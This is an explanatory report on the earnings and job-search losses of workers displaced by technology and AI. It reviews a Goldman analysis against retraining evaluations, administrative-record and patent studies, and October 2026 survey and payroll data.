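Firms may be waiting for a recession to lay people off, but other theories explain the low layoffs equally well. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI reduces the core tasks in people's jobs but gives them more checking and supervising to do. If so, there may be no backlog of postponed layoffs. Many firms have also barely started using AI. According to 赵, only 23% of American establishments had put it into any of their regular processes. The next recession should help distinguish these explanations. If Goldman is right, employment in AI-exposed jobs will fall further than in earlier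 downturns and will not recover when demand does.

### The retraining result

Some technology-displaced workers took a vocational or technical programme within three years of losing their jobs. Lichtenberg reports that their wages grew by about two percentage points more over the following decade, and that they were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. The comparison group appears to be technology-displaced workers who did not retrain. Mei and Rindels, quoted by Wallace, add that retrained workers tended to move into jobs with more abstract content, which made them less exposed to later automation.

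The wage gain from retraining is small. For someone who earned $50,000 before losing their job, two percentage points come to $1,000 a year by year ten, and $5,500 in total if the difference builds up evenly. If a typical spell of unemployment lasts 20 weeks and costs $19,200 in pay, a 10-point reduction in the risk of one saves about $1,900 more on average. The two gains total about $7,400, which is less than two months' pay. That could easily justify a short course taken while out of work, but not a year of full-time study that means giving up a year's earnings.

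Even this modest gain may not come from the training, because people choose whether to train. In a hypothetical group of 100 displaced workers, 40 are well organised and would see their wages grow by 14% with or without a course, while the other 60 would see 9% either way. If 30 of the first group and ten of the second sign up, wages grow by an average of 12.8% for the trainees and 9.8% for the rest. This gap of about three points is larger than Goldman's, even though the course had no effect on anyone's wages.

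Selection can also make the comparison understate what trainees gained. People who quickly find a good job have no reason to retrain, so trainees may be those with the worst prospects. Displaced workers usually find a job well within three years, and some firms send new staff on courses. If Goldman counted those courses, part of the apparent benefit of training could be the benefit of working for a better firm.

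How long people stay in the survey can also distort the comparison. People count as retrained only if they are still in the survey to report a course. Someone who leaves the survey after one year and trains in the next is counted in the comparison group, so that group contains more short records. If Goldman measured wages up to each person's last available interview, people with short records would have had less time for their pay to grow, which would make training look better than it was. They would also have had less time to become unemployed again, which would make training look worse. Requiring a full ten years of data from everyone avoids both errors but excludes the people who left.

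The 10-point difference in unemployment is open to another error of this kind, even among people with complete records. Someone on a full-time course usually isn't looking for work, so the survey does not record them as unemployed, and they have no job to lose. With an 8% chance of renewed unemployment in each year at risk, the chance of at least one spell over $n$ years is

$$1 - 0.92^{\,n}$$

which is 56.6% over ten years and 48.7% over eight. Two years of study would therefore lower the recorded risk by about 8 points without making anyone's later job more secure. Few people study for that long, and one year would account for only about 4 points. A researcher can avoid the problem by starting the count for both groups three years after the job loss, when all the training that qualifies has begun. The accounts don't mention whether Goldman did this.

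### Evaluations of training programmes

Sor quotes Goldman's conclusion that retraining programmes "could help to mitigate" some of the harm. Stronger evidence on whether retraining helps comes from studies in which something other than the worker's own choice determined who got training.

The most direct test of retraining in the United States is the evaluation by Fortson and colleagues (2017) of the federal programmes for low-income adults and displaced workers in 28 local areas. A lottery decided what each applicant could receive. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, a second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and a third could get funding for training as well. One-to-one help raised earnings, but adding the training money did not raise them further within 30 months. The follow-up was short for people who had spent part of it in class, and many applicants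 without the funding found training elsewhere, so the study is better evidence about the effect of offering money for training than about the effect of training itself.

Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is more encouraging. It examines Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that gave people who lost jobs to foreign competition retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. Workers whose case happened to reach a lenient investigator were more likely to get help, for reasons unrelated to their ability. Using records on about 300,000 workers, Hyman estimated that approval raised cumulative earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

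Goldman's figure measures wage growth up to year ten, which depends on pay at the start and end of the decade. Because the gains faded, it would show almost no benefit from a programme like this one, even though the workers earned $50,000 more over the decade. Goldman's two points could therefore understate the value of retraining as well as overstate it.

The gains from retraining seem to depend heavily on what people study. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (2005) matched college transcripts to the earnings of people displaced in Washington State in the early 1990s. They estimated that a year at community college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. The gains were 14% for men and 29% for women in technical, mathematical and scientific courses, and close to zero in other courses. The workers chose their own courses, so this is weaker evidence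 than a lottery would provide, but it suggests that an average like Goldman's could include some valuable programmes and many useless ones.

In randomised trials, the largest earnings gains come from programmes that train people for particular industries with vacancies. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed several and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%. These programmes screen applicants before randomly assigning places and mostly serve low-wage workers, so a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has just lost a middle-income job may not gain as much.

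Hyman, Lahey, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied whether training could improve displaced workers' job prospects and earnings (Harvard Gazette, 2025). They examined 1.6 million spells of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023, comparing trainees with similar people who had received only help with their job search. Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained from training, but about 25% less than workers from less exposed ones. Those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Matching similar people does not remove self-selection, and most of the study period came before generative AI was widely used.

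Training can also prepare people for work that technology later takes over. The first large federal retraining programme, which began in 1962, trained 1.9 million people over the next decade. According to Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, it typically prepared women for clerical and administrative jobs, which made up about half of the 25 disrupted occupations on Goldman's October list.

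## Studies using administrative records and patents

Administrative records are the files that governments keep to collect taxes and pay benefits. Employers report the earnings in them, so researchers can follow far more people than a survey reaches and don't have to rely on people's memories. But the files contain little else about workers, and usually omit their occupations and the reasons their jobs ended. Researchers fill those gaps in different ways, which explains much of the difference between their estimates and Goldman's.

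### Job losses in mass layoffs

Much of the later research on displacement builds on Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). For a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's employees, they linked quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 with records of each employer's size. They compared 9,568 people who left an employer between 1980 and 1986, after at least six years there, with 14,028 who stayed.

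The records did not show whether people had quit or lost their jobs, so Jacobson and colleagues counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. Some of these people may still have quit, but most were probably laid off.

Six years after leaving their firms in mass layoffs, people were earning about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their former pay. They had recovered little since the third year. People who had left healthier firms lost only half as much at first and caught up within three to five years, though more of them had probably quit.

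Pennsylvania's labour market was weak in those years, with double-digit unemployment in the west of the state. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that long-term losses would have been 30% smaller if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (2010), Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek found smaller losses in Connecticut, where displaced workers lost more than 30% of their earnings at first and up to 15% after six years.

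Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, produced national estimates from Social Security records for 1974 to 2008. Their main sample was men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and who left when the firm shrank by at least 30% over two years. They compared these men with similar men who stayed with their employers that year and the next two. Unlike Goldman's never-displaced workers, the men in the comparison group could lose their jobs later, so the bias that Krolikowski identified should be smaller.

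Men displaced during an expansion lost 25% of their former earnings in the first year, and about 10% a year from the tenth year to the twentieth. Men displaced in a recession lost 39% in the first year and 15% to 20% in the long run. Davis and von Wachter added up the losses over 20 years, discounting later ones by 5% a year, so that $1,000 lost ten years after displacement counts as about $614. The total averaged 1.7 years of former pay. It was 1.4 years for men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years for those who lost them when it was above 8%.

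If Goldman counted earnings growth from the old salary, its results are in nearly the same unit as these losses. In that case, after ten years the technology-displaced workers had lost nearly 10 points, about the same as men displaced in an ordinary mass layoff during an expansion. Goldman's other displaced workers had lost 5 points, about half as much.

### Why mass layoffs cost more

A survey of all displaced workers includes many people who had recently started the job they lost. Davis and von Wachter cite official figures for 2007 to 2009, when 6.9 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years and 8.5 million lost jobs they had held for less. More than half of these workers would therefore not have qualified for the Social Security sample. Losses from displacement tend to rise with time in the job, and Goldman's fairly young panels must include many people who had not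 held their jobs for long.

Long-serving workers lose more partly because they are more likely to have found an employer that suits them. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) describes research by Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury on people displaced between 2008 and 2010. Five years later, these workers still earned 15% less than before. According to Equitable Growth, losing a good match with their employer explained more of the long-term decline for those with long tenure than lost seniority, eroded skills or a move to a lower-paying firm.

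Mass layoffs also put many people with similar experience on the same local job market at once. Jacobson and colleagues found that long-term earnings losses were $700 a quarter larger for people who lost jobs around Pittsburgh than for people who lost jobs around Philadelphia, even after accounting for their former industry.

The year from which losses are measured matters at least as much. Displaced workers in Pennsylvania began to fall behind their expected earnings about three years before they left their jobs, and by their last quarter they were $1,000 below. With only one year of earlier earnings, Jacobson and colleagues would have estimated a loss nearly 50% smaller. Goldman's panels go back further than that for most workers, but it is unclear which year Mei and Rindels measured from. If they used the last year before the layoff, a true loss of 10% could appear as about 5%, the loss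 they found for other displaced workers.

Surveys do not by themselves produce smaller estimates of losses. Davis and von Wachter point out that panel surveys with a comparison group give results similar to those from administrative records, even when the surveys include layoffs at all kinds of firms. Couch and Placzek's Connecticut figures also match estimates from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. But the choice of comparison group affects estimates from both kinds of data. Using Social Security records, von Wachter and colleagues found that estimated losses fell by about a quarter when the comparison group also included people who had left their employers outside mass layoffs.

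### Matching patents to job tasks

Mass layoffs can happen for many reasons, and none of these studies isolates layoffs caused by technology. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues instead looked for patents whose wording resembled the tasks of particular occupations, then followed the earnings of people who did those tasks (*Technology and Labor Displacement*, 2023, revised November 2025).

1. They took written descriptions of each occupation's tasks from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and had the language model GPT-4 label each task as routine or non-routine. It labelled about 62% as routine. The resulting scores for occupations had a correlation of 81% with an older index of routine work.
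2. They selected breakthrough patents, the 10% with the highest scores for importance. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.
3. They turned each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, using a published dictionary that gives words with similar meanings similar numbers. Words that were common in that text but rare elsewhere counted for more.
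4. They compared the vector of each patent, $X_b$, with the vector of each occupation's routine tasks, $X_o$, and did the same for its non-routine tasks.

The measure of similarity is

$$\rho = \frac{X_b \cdot X_o}{\lVert X_b \rVert \, \lVert X_o \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Kogan and colleagues adjusted the scores for changes in how people write patents, discarded the lowest 80% and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. An occupation's exposure in a given industry and year is then

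$$\xi = \theta \ln\left(1 + \sum_b \tilde{\rho}_b\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the share of the occupation's tasks that are routine and the sum adds the rescaled scores $\tilde{\rho}_b$ of that year's breakthrough patents from firms in the industry. If 80% of a clerk's tasks are routine and two patents score 0.5 and 0.3, exposure is $0.8 \times \ln 1.8$, or about 0.47. Five times as many such patents would raise it to about 1.29, less than three times as much, because the logarithm limits the influence of industries with very many patents.

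Patents close to an occupation's routine tasks count as labour-saving, and patents close to its non-routine tasks count as labour-augmenting, meaning they help people do the work. For example, an automated payment system for car parks matches the routine tasks of parking attendants, while a system for estimating construction costs matches the non-routine tasks of architects. One invention can be both. A process for copying DNA is labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

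Employment fell in occupations more exposed to labour-saving patents and rose in those more exposed to labour-augmenting ones. Kogan and colleagues compared occupations that were more exposed than 90% of the others with those at the median. Over the following decade, high exposure to labour-saving patents was associated with a 4.6% fall in the total pay of an occupation within an industry, mostly because fewer people worked in it. High exposure to labour-augmenting patents was associated with a 9.1% rise in total pay.

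The measure also identifies order clerks, one of the occupations on Goldman's October list. Patents related to their routine tasks surged in the 1990s as online shopping developed, and their hourly wages later fell by about 20% relative to those of other clerical workers.

The method's weak point is timing, because a patent's date shows when an office granted it, and firms may have started using the invention earlier or much later. Similar wording also doesn't prove that a machine replaced anyone. But the method detects new technology without first looking at which occupations shrank, so it avoids the hindsight problem in Goldman's choice of occupations.

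### How exposure to patents affected earnings

Kogan and colleagues linked Social Security earnings to answers from a large household survey, which supplied the occupations missing from the earnings records. The sample contains about 2.8 million yearly observations of workers aged 25 to 55, from 1981 to 2016. They compared workers who were the same age and had similar past earnings, either in different occupations in the same industry or in the same occupation in different industries. For instance, an order clerk at a wholesaler might work in an industry with many relevant patents, while one at a hospital does not.

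Moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving technology reduced workers' earnings over the next five years by 2.2% to 2.9%. The effect over ten years was similar or somewhat larger. For comparison, the Great Recession reduced average earnings growth over five years by 5.2 percentage points.

Inventors might target work that is already in decline, or work whose pay has risen unusually fast. To check whether this affected their estimates, Kogan and colleagues predicted each industry's new patents from breakthroughs in other technical fields at least five years earlier. The estimates barely changed. Workers' past earnings growth also did not predict their later exposure.

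The average loss looks small beside Goldman's because most exposed workers did not lose their jobs. Higher exposure raised the chance of losing a job over five years by 1.1 percentage points, from about 17%. Earnings typically fell by about 60% for people who lost one. Multiplying the extra risk by that loss (94 log points, the unit of the regressions) gives an average loss of about 1%, nearly half of the 2.2% average loss. This calculation probably overstates the cost of job loss, because Kogan and colleagues couldn't observe layoffs. They counted people as having lost a job only if they changed employer and their earnings growth was in the bottom fifth that year, which excludes anyone who moved without a large loss.

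Labour-augmenting inventions also hurt many of the people already doing the work. Their earnings fell by 1% to 1.7% over five years, while newcomers earned 2.4% to 4.1% more relative to similar existing workers. Kogan and colleagues think the new tools required skills that existing workers lacked. Consistent with this, the losses fell on older and better-paid workers and reached 4.6% for the top 5% of earners within an occupation and industry. Losses from labour-saving inventions did not vary noticeably with age, education or pay.

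The first version of the study, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues' *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (2021), did not separate the two types of invention. It reported that workers who were older, less educated or higher-paid lost more from technology in general. The later version attributes the differences by age and pay to tools that change a job rather than replace the person doing it.

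These estimates leave out benefits that reach everyone in an industry. Kogan and colleagues estimated those benefits separately and found that one standard deviation more innovation in an industry (a typical difference between industries) raised workers' earnings by about 2.5% over five years, apart from the direct effect on exposed workers. Some of the never-displaced workers in Goldman's study may have gained in this way. If so, part of their lead over technology-displaced workers comes from pay rises that the new technology made possible.

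### Rising software requirements

Braxton and Taska come closest to Goldman's comparison between groups of displaced workers. They used job adverts and the Displaced Worker Supplement, an addition to the monthly household survey that asks about job losses in the past three years. Their main sample is 6,742 displaced workers who had found work again. In their *Online Appendix* (2022), they report that each standard deviation of growth in an occupation's software requirements lowered earnings after displacement by about 3.4%. It also made workers 14.6 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. About a third of the sample made such a move.

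The 3.4% loss is close to the pay cut of more than 3% that technology-displaced workers in Goldman's study took when they found new jobs. But Goldman also found that these workers searched about a month longer, whereas Braxton and Taska did not find that exposed workers stayed unemployed longer, even when they included people who had not yet found a job.

The choice of occupations probably explains this difference. Software requirements grew fastest in fields such as architecture and engineering. On average, the occupations where they grew fastest neither shrank nor expanded, and their pay rose faster than elsewhere. An architect who hasn't learned the latest design software may find other work quickly but at lower pay, whereas a typist is looking for work when employers want fewer typists. Falling demand for the occupation may therefore explain the longer search in Goldman's study, while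 outdated skills can reduce pay whether or not demand is falling.

Braxton and Taska also split their sample by time out of work. Exposure reduced earnings about as much for people who found work within seven weeks as for people who took longer. Seven weeks is too short to lose much skill, so these workers probably already lacked the skills the technology required when they lost their jobs.

### Declining occupations, automating firms and robots

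Studies that include people who kept their jobs, such as Kogan and colleagues' study, generally find smaller average losses. In Sweden, Edin and colleagues estimated a loss of 2% to 5% of cumulative earnings across everyone who started in a declining occupation. People near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost 8% to 11%. The losses came from lower pay while in work, fewer years of employment, and more time unemployed or retraining.

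James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge studied automation at individual firms in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023). They used Dutch records from 2000 to 2016 that include each firm's spending on automation. When that spending jumped, they followed the firm's established employees and compared them with employees of firms that automated later. Over five years, the workers lost about 9% of one year's earnings, mainly because they spent more days out of work. Older workers lost more. The firms' investments in computers caused no such losses.

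The Dutch loss is about 1.8% a year, close to Kogan and colleagues' 2.2% to 2.9% in the United States. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the Dutch figure is the effect of a firm's investment, while the American figure is the effect of greater exposure to patents. Lower pay accounts for little of the Dutch loss, which contrasts more clearly with Goldman's results. Kogan and colleagues suggest that labour market differences may explain why American and European studies disagree. If wages are harder to cut in the Netherlands, for example, workers there may wait longer for a job instead of accepting a worse-paid one.

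Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, estimated the "career value" of an occupation in a local area. This is the lifetime earnings a person there can expect, taking into account the chance of moving into better-paid occupations. They combined more than 18 million American CVs from 2000 to 2017 with official wage data, and compared areas whose industries used more robots with areas whose industries used fewer. To separate the effect of robots from other local changes, they used the spread of robots in European countries to predict adoption in the United States.

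One more industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two-thirds of that came from lower wages and one-third from a smaller chance of moving up. A production worker who keeps the same job at the same pay can therefore lose future income if the supervisor's job disappears. People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, and a college education gave little protection.

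These local effects complicate Goldman's comparison with never-displaced workers. The comparison understates the harm to displaced workers if robots also reduce the prospects of people who keep their jobs, and overstates it if new technology raises pay across an industry, as Kogan and colleagues found. Both could happen at once, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger for the office occupations that make up much of Goldman's October list.

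### Comparing the results

| Study | Who counts as affected | Compared with | Main estimate | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Rindels | People displaced from technology-disrupted occupations | Never-displaced workers | Nearly 10 points less earnings growth | 10 years |
| Jacobson and colleagues | Long-serving employees who left in mass layoffs | Employees who stayed | Loss of 25% of former earnings | 6 years |
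| Davis and von Wachter | Men displaced in mass layoffs after at least 3 years in the job | Similar men who stayed for the next 2 years | Loss of about 10% of former earnings (expansions) or 15–20% (recessions) | 10 to 20 years |
| Kogan and colleagues | Everyone with high exposure to labour-saving patents | Similar workers with less exposure | 2.2–2.9% lower earnings | 5 years |
| Braxton and Taska | People displaced from occupations with fast-growing software requirements | Other displaced workers | 3.4% lower earnings per standard deviation | Up to 3 years |
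| Edin and colleagues | Everyone who started in a declining occupation | Similar workers in other occupations | Loss of 2–5% of cumulative earnings | 28 years |
| Bessen and colleagues | Established employees of firms that automated | Employees of firms that automated later | Loss of 9% of one year's earnings | 5 years |
| Petrova and colleagues | Everyone in areas with more robots | People in areas with fewer robots | 1.5% lower career value per extra robot per 1,000 workers | Expected career |

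In every design, the workers most directly affected lose on average. The losses persist for up to 20 years in the Social Security records, and the effect of labour-saving patents is at least as large after ten years as after five. This is good support for both the direction and the persistence of Goldman's result. Braxton and Taska's evidence covers at most three years, so it can't show whether the extra loss from outdated skills lasts a decade.

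The studies also broadly agree that people who have to change their line of work lose more. In Pennsylvania, displaced manufacturing workers who left manufacturing earned 38% less than expected six years later. Those who stayed in the sector lost about half as much, 18% to 20%, whether or not they remained in the same narrow industry. The records don't list occupations, so they support Goldman's finding on occupational downgrading only indirectly. Braxton and Taska's evidence on moves to lower-paying occupations is more direct. Some of the workers who left manufacturing may have had worse prospects anyway, but Jacobson and colleagues adjusted for steady differences in earnings between people.

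The estimates differ in size mainly because they average over different groups. If one worker in ten loses a job and 25% of their earnings, the average loss across all ten is 2.5%. Kogan and colleagues' small figure is therefore compatible with large losses among workers who lose their jobs to technology. They also compare workers within the same occupation, which lowers the figure further by removing any decline that affects the occupation in every industry. For example, the economy-wide collapse of typing jobs counts in Goldman's study but largely drops out of theirs. At the other extreme, the Pennsylvania figure covers long-serving workers in a severe downturn and compares them with people who kept their jobs throughout.

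The results by age are harder to reconcile with Goldman's finding that younger technology-displaced workers had about half the losses. In the Social Security records, men displaced at 31 to 40 lost 7.7% of what they would otherwise have earned, and men displaced at 41 to 50 lost 15.9%. This resembles Goldman's pattern, but Davis and von Wachter counted losses over 20 years for the younger men and 15 for the older ones, which exaggerates the difference because losses are largest early on. The ranking also changes when losses are measured in years of former pay. Men displaced in their twenties lost 2.1 years' worth, more than any older group, because their pay had been low and would have risen quickly.

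Those men lost their jobs in mass layoffs of every kind, so older workers may lose more from any displacement. The studies that isolate the extra effect of technology support this. Kogan and colleagues found no age pattern in the harm from labour-saving patents. Among displaced workers, Braxton and Taska found almost the same extra loss at ages 25 to 44 as at 45 to 65, although their samples are too small to rule out a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points. Goldman's age gap may therefore reflect displacement in general more than technology. The robot study found larger losses for mid-career workers, but those losses include lost chances of promotion among people who were never displaced.

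Edin and colleagues found the largest earnings losses among the lowest-paid workers in an occupation, while Kogan and colleagues found that labour-augmenting patents hurt the best-paid most. These results concern different kinds of change. The lowest-paid workers in a shrinking occupation may be the first to lose their jobs and have the fewest alternatives. A new tool that changes how people do a job costs the best-paid more because their pay depended on mastering the old method. Kogan and colleagues also found that labour-saving patents raised the risk of job loss somewhat more for lower-paid workers, which fits Edin and colleagues' Swedish result.

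## The October 2026 survey evidence on workers in AI-exposed jobs

On 29 October 2026 Mei published a follow-up note on people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since the start of 2025. Lichtenberg reports that they took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing the old one. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies. The note was Goldman's first check of whether the historical pattern held for jobs lost in the years of generative AI.

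### The Displaced Worker Supplement

Mei used the Displaced Worker Supplement, the source of Braxton and Taska's sample of people who lost jobs. The government adds it every second January to its monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask whether each household member aged 20 or over lost or left a job in the past three calendar years because the employer closed or moved, abolished the position or shift, or had too little work. One member can answer for another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts people as displaced only if they give one of those reasons, and none of the questions it lists mentions AI.

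Displaced workers then report when they lost the job, how long they had held it, what it paid, and its industry and occupation. They also report how long they went without work and what they earn now. The supplement leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance translator who loses every client to AI does not count as displaced.

The supplement asks people about their past jobs once, while a panel survey interviews the same people for decades. A bookkeeper laid off in March 2025, for example, would report his old pay from memory in January 2026, and no one would interview him again in 2035 to ask how his earnings had grown. The supplement also doesn't collect past pay from people who kept their jobs, so Mei could not use it to repeat the ten-year comparison with never-displaced workers. Its advantages are that the results come out quickly (the Bureau of Labor Statistics published those for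 2023 to 2025 in August 2026) and cover workers of all ages from 20 up.

### How firm the results are

Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs took longer to return to full-time work than other displaced workers, by about five weeks if they were 35 or over and about three weeks if they were younger. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work and were less likely to hold a second job afterward.

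Mei's sample contains more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, or about 1,500 a year. If 500 of the people who lost jobs in 2025 had held AI-exposed jobs and 1,000 had not, and search times have a standard deviation of 20 weeks, the standard error of the gap in average search time between the two groups is about 1.1 weeks. Chance is then unlikely to explain a gap of a month. If both groups also split evenly by age, the standard error of the difference between the older and younger workers' gaps is about 2.2 weeks. The reported difference is only two weeks, so the age pattern is much less certain than the overall delay.

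The one-year unemployment figure is harder to interpret because the latest interviews took place in January 2026. By then, people who lost jobs during 2025 had lost them six or seven months earlier on average, and only those who lost them in January 2025 had reached a full year. Mei may have projected the figure from how quickly people were finding work, or included job losses from 2023 and 2024.

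The two main results also don't fit together easily. If people find work at a steady rate, the share still looking after $t$ weeks is

$$e^{-t/m}$$

where $m$ is the average length of a search in weeks. With averages of 20 and 24 weeks, 7.4% of the first group and 11.5% of the second are still looking after a year, a gap of about 4 points. Under this assumption an extra month of searching cannot produce a gap much above 4.5 points, whatever the starting average. Mei found 10.

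Perhaps most people from AI-exposed jobs find work nearly as fast as anyone else, while a minority stay out of work for a long time. Or the extra month may cover only people who had already found work, which would hide much of the true delay. If job losses are spread evenly over the year before the interview, completed searches in the example average about 11 and 12 weeks, so a true gap of four weeks appears to be less than one week.

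### AI exposure as a label

*AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) rates a job's exposure to AI by which tasks it involves and how well AI can do them. Its most exposed occupations include mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders. Proofreaders are also on Goldman's list of 25 occupations disrupted by known technologies, so a proofreader laid off in 2025 could count as AI-exposed even if AI had little to do with the job loss.

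*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) measures an occupation's exposure to AI in two main ways. One uses GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each of the occupation's tasks. The other counts how often people use the AI model Claude for those tasks, and separates requests to do the work from requests for help with it. An occupation can score highly on either measure even if a given employer doesn't use AI.

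According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, only 25% of American establishments were using AI by the time of Goldman's December update. Large firms use it more, so the share of workers affected is probably higher than that, but some people in Mei's exposed group must have lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cancelled contract or a merger.

Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI compared with the 7.4 million job losers the survey counted. Goldman tallied 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, which would be less than 3% of the survey's total even if all of them had happened in the United States before the January 2026 interviews. The true share could be higher, because the tally leaves out layoffs by employers that don't name AI as the reason. But a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas peaked at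 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, too late for any of those workers to appear in Mei's data.

### The figures for all displaced workers

In 2023–25, 7.4 million people were displaced, up from 6.3 million in 2021–23. About 3.3 million of the 7.4 million had held their jobs for at least three years. Among these long-tenured workers, about 49% of those who had lost full-time jobs and were working full time again by January 2026 earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. More than a quarter earned at least 20% less.

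These figures cover job losses from every cause, so they don't measure AI's effect. Manufacturing accounted for 215,000 of the 746,000 increase in long-tenured displaced workers, and factory workers are not the people language models are most likely to replace. The fall from 62% to 49% may also partly reflect slower overall wage growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't mention adjusting for inflation, and pay and prices rose unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, which made it easier to match an old salary in dollars.

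The share of long-tenured workers who had found work barely changed, at 66.1% against 65.7%. It also differed little between broad groups of occupations. Office and professional workers had not fallen behind service and factory workers, as they probably would have if AI had badly damaged their prospects by the end of 2025. Such broad groups could still hide a serious effect on a few narrow occupations.

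The narrower groups show why Mei's unemployment result needs to be reported with an employment figure. The table covers everyone displaced in 2023–25, however long they had held the job.

| Occupation of the lost job | Employed in January 2026 | Unemployed | Neither working nor looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers | 67.6% | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| Professional and related | 71.6% | 15.5% | 12.9% |
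| Office and administrative support | 65.8% | 27.8% | 6.4% |
| Transport and moving materials | 58.3% | 23.6% | 18.1% |

Office workers were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unemployed than displaced workers as a whole, but only 1.8 points less likely to have a job. Most of the unemployment gap arose because few office workers had given up looking for work. Transport workers had lower unemployment than office workers but were much less likely to have a job. If people from AI-exposed jobs kept searching while others dropped out, Mei's 10-point gap could overstate how far they had fallen behind in finding work.

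### The parallel with earlier technologies

The one-month delay matches what Mei and Rindels found among workers displaced from technology-disrupted occupations since 1980. The match is less informative than it looks, because the occupations in the April note had already shrunk, while AI-exposed occupations on the whole have not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations in their data.

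The gap in the October data should therefore be smaller, since AI probably caused only some of the exposed group's job losses. If it caused a fifth of them, and everyone else in the group searched no longer than other displaced workers, the people who lost work to AI would have had to search for an extra five months to produce an average delay of one month. That is possible, but it seems more likely that something was slowing the search for most people from these occupations, regardless of why they lost their jobs.

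AI could be responsible for that too, if employers that use it advertise fewer openings. But hiring for this kind of work may have weakened for other reasons. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, quoted in the Miami Herald, found that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations began to fall behind those in other occupations before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Long searches have become more common outside AI-exposed jobs as well. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that the share of unemployed people who have been out of work for six months or more is higher than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. A general rise would cancel out in Mei's comparison of the two groups, but a rise concentrated among graduates would not, because AI-exposed jobs employ more of them. The Minneapolis Fed reports that graduates are still underrepresented among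 the long-term unemployed, but less so than they used to be.

Mei's sample could help separate these explanations because it goes back to job losses in 2016. If people from the same occupations already took a month longer to find work in 2018, generative AI cannot be the reason. A gap that opened only after firms adopted AI would be better evidence that AI caused it, although a slump in office hiring at the same time could still be the cause.

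The October data don't show whether job loss does lasting harm. The main April finding is lower earnings growth over ten years, and workers displaced in 2025 won't have a ten-year record until 2035. Even then, the surveys behind the April note won't show what happened to workers who were young in 2025, because the younger cohort in those surveys was already in its forties that year. The pay figures that Lichtenberg sets beside Mei's findings cover all displaced workers, not just those from AI-exposed jobs. Workers who take a month longer to find a job could still have fully recovered two years later.

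### Young people who were never hired

A survey of people who lost jobs also misses people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs of them in payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for other employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 million to 5 million employees in any month, and sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

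Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were later about 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest, so the study describes young people's employment in exposed occupations as 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

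The gap comes from slower hiring rather than layoffs. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. For example, an insurer might have 100 junior claims analysts, of whom 40 move on each year. If it hires 29 replacements instead of the usual 40, it has 89 analysts a year later without having laid anyone off. The 11 people it would once have hired have not lost a job, so a survey of job losses would not count them.

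Some evidence suggests that AI caused the fall in hiring. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, with no similar fall where they mainly use it for help. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But education may account for part of the decline. In one set of estimates, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs cut that gap to 9 points, with a standard error of about 5. Weak demand for graduates in general could explain much of the gap, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may be reducing that demand. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys.

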